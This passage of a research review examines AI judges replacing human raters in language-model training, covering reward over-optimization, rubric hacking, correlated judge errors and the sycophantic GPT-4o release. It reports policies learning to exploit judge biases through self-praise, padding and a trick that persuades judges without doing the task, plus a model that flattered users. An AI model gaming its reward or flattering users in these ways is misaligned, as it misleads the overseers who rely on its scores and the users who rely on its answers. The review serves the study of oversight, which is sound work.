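Bias is the judge's systematic error, and noise is its random error. Reward hacking happens when training raises the average bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

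Noise gives the policy nothing to learn, because it helps any given habit as often as it hurts it. Bias can be learned, sometimes more easily than quality. Suppose that checking a calculation adds 1 point to an answer's true quality, and the policy does it in 2% of its answers. A confident tone adds nothing, but the judge gives it 0.3 points, and half of the policy's answers already have it. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, the push towards a habit is proportional to

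*p*(1 − *p*) × reward for the habit,

where *p* is how often the policy already shows it. That comes to about 0.02 for checking and 0.075 for the tone. Training therefore pushes almost four times as hard towards the tone, which earns less than a third as much.

To observe this, Wang and colleagues built a judge with known biases and used it to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following and medical questions. The reward was an AI judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular layout. The model learned to pursue the bonus in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. It learned quickly when the feature often appeared in good answers. Self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, took over 450 steps on both kinds of question. A judge could therefore look safe in a short trial run only because the model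 hadn't yet found the judge's weakness.

The damage could be large. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against criteria written by physicians, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the self-praise bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. But some of the hacked models lost little or nothing on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where an AI judge compares two answers. The researchers suspect that this judge also rewarded the same features.

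### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score peaked and then fell.

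They tracked how far each policy had moved from its starting point using a distance *d*, the square root of a standard measure of difference between probability distributions called KL divergence. One way to optimize is best-of-*n*, where the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. The true score *R* then followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α reflects how much the reward model helps at first and β how quickly its errors take over. The peak comes at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole improvement has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

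Random error alone would not produce the fall in true quality. If true quality and the reward model's error were independent and followed bell curves, with variances of 1 and 0.5, each extra point of reward would still bring two-thirds of a point of quality on average. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

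Larger reward models and more labels improved results and reduced over-optimization. RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the starting point worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimized no more than one with 1.2 billion.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too.

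Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can safely optimize with a given number of labels. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and up to 300,000 comparisons, they found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence, or *d*². Once *K* passes about ln *M*, more optimization adds nothing and risks making the policy worse. The logarithm is bad news for anyone relying on quantity, because going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%. Even that is optimistic for cheap labels. The labels in this study came from the same model that defined the truth, so they had random errors at most and no systematic ones.

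### How much does a better judge help?

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can measure true quality without another model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school word problems. The reward was an AI judge's confidence that a solution was right, and the judge never saw the correct answer. The table covers the smaller policy, which got 33% of test problems right before training. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that 80% of right answers would pass at the start.

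| Judge | Ranks a right answer above a wrong one | Wrong answers passed at the start | Wrong answers passed late in training | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 74% | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84% | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89% | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 83% | 27% | 89% | 21% |

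Every judge looked usable at the start. Even the weakest passed 80% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, which gives it a *J* of about 0.35 in Rad and colleagues' terms. A positive *J* should make wrong answers disappear, but *J* can drift during training. Within 150 steps this judge was passing 99% of wrong answers, so its *J* was at most 0.01.

Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, judges that ranked answers better in the starting test were generally fooled less. But the test was only a rough guide, since the Llama judge and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge ranked answers almost equally well and ended up ten percentage points apart. The answers that fooled the judges contained ordinary mistakes. In one, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

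None of the judges produced a detectable gain in accuracy. For the smaller policy, the judges may not be the reason, because rewarding it for correct answers didn't clearly help either. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points when rewarded for correct answers, so its lack of a detectable gain under the judges was due to the judges themselves.

The same thing happens with far more capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When they rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy reached 77.3%. An even weaker judge failed sooner. The researchers could see the peak because they had the answers, but a developer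 who needs an AI judge usually doesn't have them and so can't tell when to stop training.

### Marking against a rubric

A rubric might seem to solve this, because it replaces one vague question about quality with many narrow ones, which AI judges answer best. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the judge considers met:

reward = weight of criteria met ÷ weight of all criteria.

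If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last, the answer scores 0.7. When a criterion describes a fault, avoiding the fault counts as meeting it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions. One version had GPT-4o-mini as its judge, and another had GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs more to run. A panel of three still stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers against the same rubrics but took no part in training.

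Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and counted those that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
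| New credits the panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two-thirds of what had been credited as new progress in training. The true share could be higher, because a credit counted as wrong only if all three models on the panel rejected it. The share rose by about 25 percentage points for both the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, so using a more capable policy did not reduce the problem.

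Results on HealthBench were similar. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy lost a quarter of its gain, though the scores they list show a loss of about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

The difference between the two judges was hard to predict from a fixed test. The researchers also compared them with human experts on about 3,000 medical and 3,000 science judgements, scoring accuracy on a scale up to 100. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B and the panel members scored about 80 in both. A developer who saw a gap of four to six points could easily have chosen the cheaper judge.

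Both judges made the same three kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. The judges gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a claim that was on the right topic but wasn't the one required. Each kind made up roughly a third of the cases.

The weak judge's scores rose almost to the end, so they gave no reason to stop training. But the researchers found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. In all four runs, the two likelihoods were closest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

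### What the rubric leaves out

A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward the wrong thing. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the answers of the model from before this training on 78.4% of prompts. The table gives the panel's average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

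| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a suggestion to see a doctor. Less than 9% went to being correct or to leaving something out. Listing what belongs in an answer is fairly easy, but nobody can list every way it might mislead. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and made more claims, including more false ones. The policy met 42.5% of the criteria about content, up from 27.6%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly.

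This supports the premise that qualities that aren't measured are lost, and losing factual accuracy in medical advice is serious. The evidence is correlational, though, since nobody retrained the policy with better-balanced rubrics. The judges marking without a rubric also had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate conciseness, so they were bound to mark long answers harshly. The result was closer in science, where the trained policy still won 37.6% of comparisons.

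A benchmark that uses rubrics can have the same gap. The policy trained with the strong judge improved on HealthBench, but when the panel rated its HealthBench answers without rubrics, it scored them slightly lower than the original model's (4.41 compared with 4.64). The physicians' criteria gave errors only 22.5% of the weight, though that was more than the training rubrics gave them.

### Making the reward harder to exploit

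One easy defence is to keep changing what the policy is rewarded for. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to a prompt were marked on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stayed fair. A trick that satisfies a single criterion then earns reward only some of the time, while a better answer tends to score well whichever criteria remain.

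GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored the policy on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. The table gives Claude's scores for a policy with 8 billion parameters.

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric, best score | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| Full rubric, average late in training | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Half the criteria dropped, best score | 31.5% | 69.8% |
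| Half the criteria dropped, average late in training | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the policy fell 16 points from its peak by the end of the 600 steps, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric was left.

The evidence that dropout helps is stronger for science than for medicine. All six science runs with dropout, across three model sizes, beat the matching run without it by 2 to 7 points. The largest medical gain was 3 points, from 23.2% to 26.2% for a 4-billion-parameter policy, but a second run with the same settings reached only 23.1%. Most of the other results come from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

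Dropout also can't reward anything missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses this gap by repairing defects in rubrics before training.

Kenton and colleagues tried debate instead. Before the judge decided on each solution, the policy also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. In early trials, the critic's arguments grew longer and won almost every time because the judge favoured length, so the researchers had to limit them to 150 words.

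These defences all keep the same judge throughout. A developer can also update the judge with new expert feedback as the policy changes.

### When the reference judge is also an AI

All of these studies except the mathematics experiments measure true quality with a stronger AI model. Mahmoud and colleagues showed that their panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. But they tested this on answers from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained against a rubric. Like any fixed test of a judge, this doesn't show whether the agreement holds for answers from models that have been trained that way. They also don't rule out that the panel and the training judges share some blind spots.

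Yang and colleagues offer a partial answer. A constant bias in the reference judge would make all its scores too high or too low, but it wouldn't make them fall while the training judge's scores rose. Such a fall is therefore fairly good evidence that something has gone wrong. A rise in the reference judge's scores is harder to trust, because the policy may have learned to fool both judges.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case of this. They trained smaller judges to imitate the scores of a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The two kinds agreed with the reference about equally well on a fixed test. But when the judges were used to reward policies, those trained with the immediate judges soon scored worse with the reference, in the pattern Gao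 and colleagues had described, while those trained with the reasoning judges scored very well.

Running the reasoning judges took as many computers as training the policy. Their high scores were misleading, because the policy had found a systematic way to persuade judges that its answers were good without doing what the user asked. This worked on the reference judge, even though its instructions included a rule meant to prevent such tricks. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for Arena-Hard. On that benchmark, a policy built on Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time at creative writing and ranked above several much more capable models. The benchmark score alone would not have revealed the problem, which became obvious when the researchers read the policy's answers.

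## Which safety checks are lost when people stop rating outputs?

Liu, Yu and colleagues found their policy's trick by reading its answers. Human raters read answers as part of their job, so a developer who replaces them can lose safety checks as well as labels. Raters can notice faults that nobody told them to look for, and their mistakes may differ from the policy's. The developer can also learn from their disagreements about what makes a good answer, and use their verdicts as a standard for checking cheaper judges.

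### Mistakes the policy doesn't share

Suppose a policy gets 10% of a set of yes/no questions wrong, and a judge working alone would also get 10% wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of the questions (10% of 10%), and the judge can object to the policy's other wrong answers. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the judge will approve every wrong answer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), the share of cases that both get wrong is

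*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

| Correlation between errors | Missed when both are wrong 10% of the time | Missed when both are wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.34 | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.53 | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The two middle correlations come from *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops that used a panel of 21 AI judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 on average between judges from the same model family, and at 0.34 between judges from different families. If both models have 10% error rates, choosing a judge from another family would cut missed errors from 5.8% to 4.1%. Halving both models' error rates instead would cut missed errors to 2.8%.

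Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. They tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's classification from its internal activations. Pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the activations another way, that share rose slightly.

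The overlap may also grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions just by both being right, so the paper's measure of similarity removes agreement due to chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

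The researchers grouped models by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. Both studies used models that are now old, and people might also have fallen for a tempting wrong option. Still, the results give developers little reason to expect that stronger judges will make more independent errors.

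Shared mistakes also make AI judges favour models like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike*, nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model got more multiple-choice versions of the questions right (51% compared with 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

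Kim and colleagues describe how a judge's own mistakes distort its ratings. The judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from the same company. It also marks right answers as wrong when it would have got the question wrong, so it underrates stronger models. Using such a judge to train a stronger policy could push the policy away from correct answers that the judge didn't know.

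*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges and found that the model family whose answers they preferred varied and wasn't always their own.

### Cheap judges that err in the same places

A judge built differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. The language-model judges cost between 16 and 357 times as much. All the judges applied the same criteria to the same material, which included essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers that people had already rated.

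The researchers took the 12 most confident errors that each decision model, Jev and the Decider, made in each of seven sets of graded ratings, for a total of 84 errors per model. They then checked how three inexpensive language-model judges had rated the same cases. The judges gave the same wrong verdict as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

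This weakens a common way to save money, in which a cheap judge handles most outputs and passes the ones it scores with low confidence to a better judge. Rao and Callison-Burch tested such combinations with inexpensive language models as the second judge. Even when they used the human labels to choose the best cut-off for passing cases on, these combinations beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The cheap judge's high-confidence mistakes never reached the second judge, which would usually have made the same mistakes anyway.

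Some of these errors are debatable, because an error here means a disagreement with the human label. In sets with several raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The judges may also have lacked instructions that the raters had.

Adding more judges doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that *n* judges are worth is about

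*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

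By the same measure, ten human opinions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. People share mistakes too, but apparently fewer. However, the comparison is biased in people's favour, because their own majority opinion counted as right.

The best evidence that AI judges' errors differ comes from Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*. They had AI judges check whether research reports and records of coding work met 2,458 specific criteria. The errors of three leading judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, overlapped by only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding. If overlap means errors that two judges share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, the errors of two independent judges who were each wrong 8% of the time would overlap by about 4%. These judges' errors were probably not independent, but they were much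 less alike than Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest.

One likely reason is that Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were vague or depended on subjective preference. When a criterion is clear, the mistakes a judge still makes may be mostly ones that other judges don't share. If so, a developer can recover part of the lost independence by writing clearer criteria, and more by using a more accurate judge. Using a judge from a different company is the easiest option to try but seems to help least.

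### Faults that nobody was looking for

An AI judge answers the question in its prompt, while a person given the same question may also mention that something else seems wrong. Such unprompted remarks matter most for harms the developer hasn't foreseen, because no rubric covers those harms.

OpenAI had a warning of this kind about the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it released and withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's later account, the update added the new reward from users' clicks, made better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

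The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. A small group of users tried the model, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their side-by-side choices and how much they used it. OpenAI's experts also talked to the model in what staff call "vibe checks". These testers are experienced model designers who know OpenAI's specification for model behavior, which discourages sycophancy.

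OpenAI staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this had become a test that a new model had to pass. The expert testers didn't identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to good test results and users' approval than to the testers' vague unease.

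OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early use that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. While it was in use, the model encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

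In this case, cheap, countable feedback outweighed the careful opinions of a few experts. Much of that feedback came from users, so this wasn't an AI judge replacing people. Keeping human raters wouldn't necessarily have helped, because paid raters sometimes reward sycophancy too, and a rater who can only click "A" or "B" can't report that both answers are troubling. OpenAI needed people who had time to explore the model and could say what bothered them, and managers who would delay a launch because of those concerns.

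Keeping this check therefore takes fairly little human work. If 20 testers each read 100 conversations, they are almost certain to see a fault that affects one conversation in a hundred. But they would probably miss much rarer faults. A fault that affects one conversation in a million would have about a 0.2% chance of appearing in those 2,000 conversations. If 500 million users each had just one conversation a week, it would appear about 500 times a week.

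OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned, in some cases, to let volunteers try models before release. The new tests should catch another sycophantic model, but only the hands-on testing and the volunteers are likely to catch a fault nobody has thought of.

An AI judge can do some of this too. CriticGPT found substantial problems in answers that human raters had called flawless, and a developer can ask any judge to report anything odd. But a judge that resembles the policy may treat the policy's odd outputs as normal.

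### Differences in what people want

Developers can also see from human ratings when people disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B. Under the formula for training a reward model, A's score should be ln(60/40), or about 0.4 points, higher than B's. If B were more accurate, a modest reward for accuracy could put it ahead. If an AI judge chose A every time, the reward model would learn a much larger gap, and the 40 people who preferred B would have no influence.

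Some evidence suggests that the judge's probabilities don't match the way people divide, so using them instead of its choices may not solve this. Kohli cites a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that AI judges are poorly calibrated on questions where people disagree. In Kohli's own experiment, disagreement among the nine AI judges correlated only weakly (0.30) with disagreement among the 100 people. Those questions were about what a sentence implies, though, so people might divide differently on questions of value.

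People also apply standards that nobody has written down. Rao and Callison-Burch included essays by people learning English, marked for qualities such as grammar and vocabulary. The human labels were in the top two levels 36.3% of the time, compared with no more than 4.2% for Jev and the three inexpensive language models. Rounding explains part of the difference, because nearly half of the human averages fell halfway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. But the AI judges also agreed with one another more than with the people. The human markers may have followed conventions about what to expect of a learner that the judges' written criteria left out. The Decider came closer to the human marks, so AI judges aren't all equally strict.

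If AI judges share a preference that people don't, a policy will learn to satisfy it. Soumik tested for such a preference with pairs of answers that had the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and bold text. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

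The comparison has very little human data, from only two annotators, Soumik and a volunteer. Soumik excluded a second volunteer who had picked the first answer every time. The two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Even if their 60 choices were independent, the true human figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 70%, and the top of that range is close to the figure for the lowest of the four judges. The judges also favoured formatting most in mathematics and factual questions, where it may help readers, and least in creative writing. The AI judges date from spring 2025. The result is a good reason to test a judge for this bias before using it, but it doesn't show what people in general prefer.

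How much variety a developer loses depends on whom the AI judge replaces. InstructGPT's labels came from about 40 contractors, who were not representative of people in general. If contractors follow a detailed guide, or the developer keeps only the majority verdict, much of the variety is lost before an AI judge is involved. Replacing a panel recruited from several countries would lose far more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often raters preferred agreeable answers and found that such panels can give quite different feedback from other groups.

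A developer can limit the loss by asking a wide range of people what they want and writing the results into the judge's instructions. Written rules can protect a minority whose preferences a majority vote would ignore. But somebody has to keep finding out what people want as they use models for new things. OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. Rules also can't settle a real disagreement. OpenAI acknowledged that with users in every culture, a single default personality "can't capture every preference".

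### A standard to measure against

If a developer stops collecting strong labels, it also becomes hard to tell how much the other checks have weakened. An AI judge's pass rate isn't the same as the share of answers that are right, because the judge fails some right answers and passes some wrong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct for this. If the judge passes a share *q* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, and a share θ of the policy's answers are right, then

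pass rate = θ*q* + (1 − θ)*f*,

and therefore

θ = (pass rate − *f*) / (*q* − *f*).

In the paper's example, a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 60% of a policy's answers are right, the judge passes 66% of all the policy's answers, and the formula recovers the true 60% from that figure. But the developer needs human labels to measure these two rates, *q* and *f*.

Those labels also go out of date. Suppose further training lowers the policy's accuracy to 50% but makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge passes 60% of them. The pass rate rises to 75%. A developer who puts the old values of *q* and *f* into the formula will conclude that accuracy has risen by 15 percentage points, to 75%, when it has actually fallen by 10.

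Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. Using the same values of *q* and *f* for two models can make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence. This problem may be usual during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, concluded that a judge's errors shift as the policy improves.

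Running more tests with the same judge doesn't correct its error, because the error is systematic. As *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) explains, if that error differs between the old and new versions of a model, the developer needs human-labelled samples from both to estimate or bound it.

The danger is greater when a developer uses one judge for several jobs. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic judges for robots, points out that the same judge may choose the training data, supply the reward, rank the finished models and decide whether a robot may carry out an action. A single error by the judge can then affect all four steps, and it looks like a correct result each time.

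A rising headline score can hide a loss in the same way. Mu and colleagues' AI-graded model beat the human-labelled one on their combined score, and only separate detectors showed that it gave more unsafe answers. In the Tencent study by Li, Xiao and colleagues, people preferred the new model's answers overall, but a separate check showed that fewer of them were satisfactory. A developer who saw only the headline number would have considered both models a success, though neither result proves that AI labels make models less safe.

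### What can be measured without people?

Gorbett and colleagues developed a check that needs no human labels. They gave two models a claim, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and, separately, its opposite. Exactly one of the claims is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be counted without knowing which claim is true.

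This check catches only some shared errors. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so the check can't distinguish them from two models that are right. In the worst case, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, while the check could certify at least 11% as false. The check also becomes less useful as judges become more consistent, because a judge that never contradicts itself will always pass, however often it is wrong.

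Human labels are therefore hard to replace, but checking a judge takes far fewer of them than training a policy does. Peng and colleagues spent about 500 hours of skilled work labelling 2,458 cases, including two independent labels per case and a review of disagreements. That is about 12 minutes per case, or $10 at an assumed $50 an hour. If 40% of a policy's answers are wrong, 800 labelled answers would include about 320 wrong ones, enough to estimate *f* to within about five percentage points. Labelling them would cost around $8,000 for each version of the model, a very small amount compared with the cost of a large training run. The check would cost much more if outputs were longer or failures were rarer.

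A few human labels can also be more useful than many AI judges. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback on 366 programs written by high-school students. AI judges approved the feedback too readily. Using a small set of human labels to model this bias reduced the largest error to 1.2%, about half that of the best combination of 14 AI judges.

Kohli, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2025 that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to any developer whose best model has no stronger model to judge it.

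The labels also have to come from people whose errors differ from the judge's. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who built the reference set share the judges' biases, estimates of the judges' shared error will be wrong with no sign that they are. This could easily happen if contractors copy their answers from a chatbot, as some OpenAI contractors did.

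This loss is the most avoidable of the four, but a developer has to keep paying to avoid it. It may also be the most serious, because without strong labels a developer can't tell whether the judge's errors now match the policy's or whether the judge's values have drifted from those of users.

### Can AI judges check more than people could?

Defenders of AI judges can reply that human raters were never much of a safety check, because they saw so few outputs. Suppose a known fault appears in one output in 10,000. People who read 1,000 outputs and recognise the fault 90% of the time will find 0.09 cases on average, so they will probably find none. An AI judge that reads 100,000 outputs and recognises the fault only 40% of the time will find about four.

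That is a strong argument for using AI judges to look for faults that somebody can describe, but a weaker one for removing people. If the judge also raises a false alarm on 1% of good outputs, someone has to pick out the four real cases from about 1,000 false ones. If the judge has the same blind spot as the policy, its chance of recognising the fault may be close to zero, in which case reading more outputs won't help.

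AI judges can also apply rules more consistently than people. The Decider gave identical verdicts when Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their requests minutes later, and only about 3% of Jev's verdicts on a set of chemistry answers changed across five runs. In the study described earlier, people who compared the same AI answers again after three days made the same choice only 68% of the time, although their question was harder and more personal. On clear criteria, the best AI judges are also about as accurate as people. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7 on research reports, compared with 94.5 for the human labellers. On coding work, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 and the human labellers 90.5.

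This evenness depends on how the developer sets up the judge. When Peng and colleagues told judges to be strict, one model's score on coding fell by 9.2 points and another's rose by 11.8. Asking a judge to check four or five criteria at once, which saves money, lowered every model's coding score, often by 10 points or more. Having a judge vote several times on the same case helped for the first three to five votes but very little after that, because repeated votes can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

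Such a mistake can also involve a safety rule. In a simplified example that Peng and colleagues based on a real case, a coding assistant had hidden instructions not to reveal passwords and not to mention this rule. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused but cited the rule as its reason. The criterion was whether the assistant had kept its hidden instructions out of its messages, but the AI judge passed the response because the assistant hadn't revealed the key. A judge that applied this reasoning consistently would pass every such refusal, so training on its verdicts would not teach the policy to stop citing the rule. A person who read a few of those refusals could spot the leak and rewrite the criterion.

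## Can a little expert feedback correct a cheap judge?

When an expert reads a few answers and rewrites a faulty criterion, the change affects every later verdict that depends on that criterion. This suggests an alternative to displacement, in which an AI judge does nearly all the scoring and experts spend their time correcting it. Its success depends on how much expert time it takes and whether the corrections remain effective while a policy trains against the judge.

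### Updating the judge as the policy changes

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried this on two tasks that have no answer key. In one, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment. In each task, the model being trained also served as the cheap judge. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for plans, stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each output it judged, then gave a score from 0 to 100.

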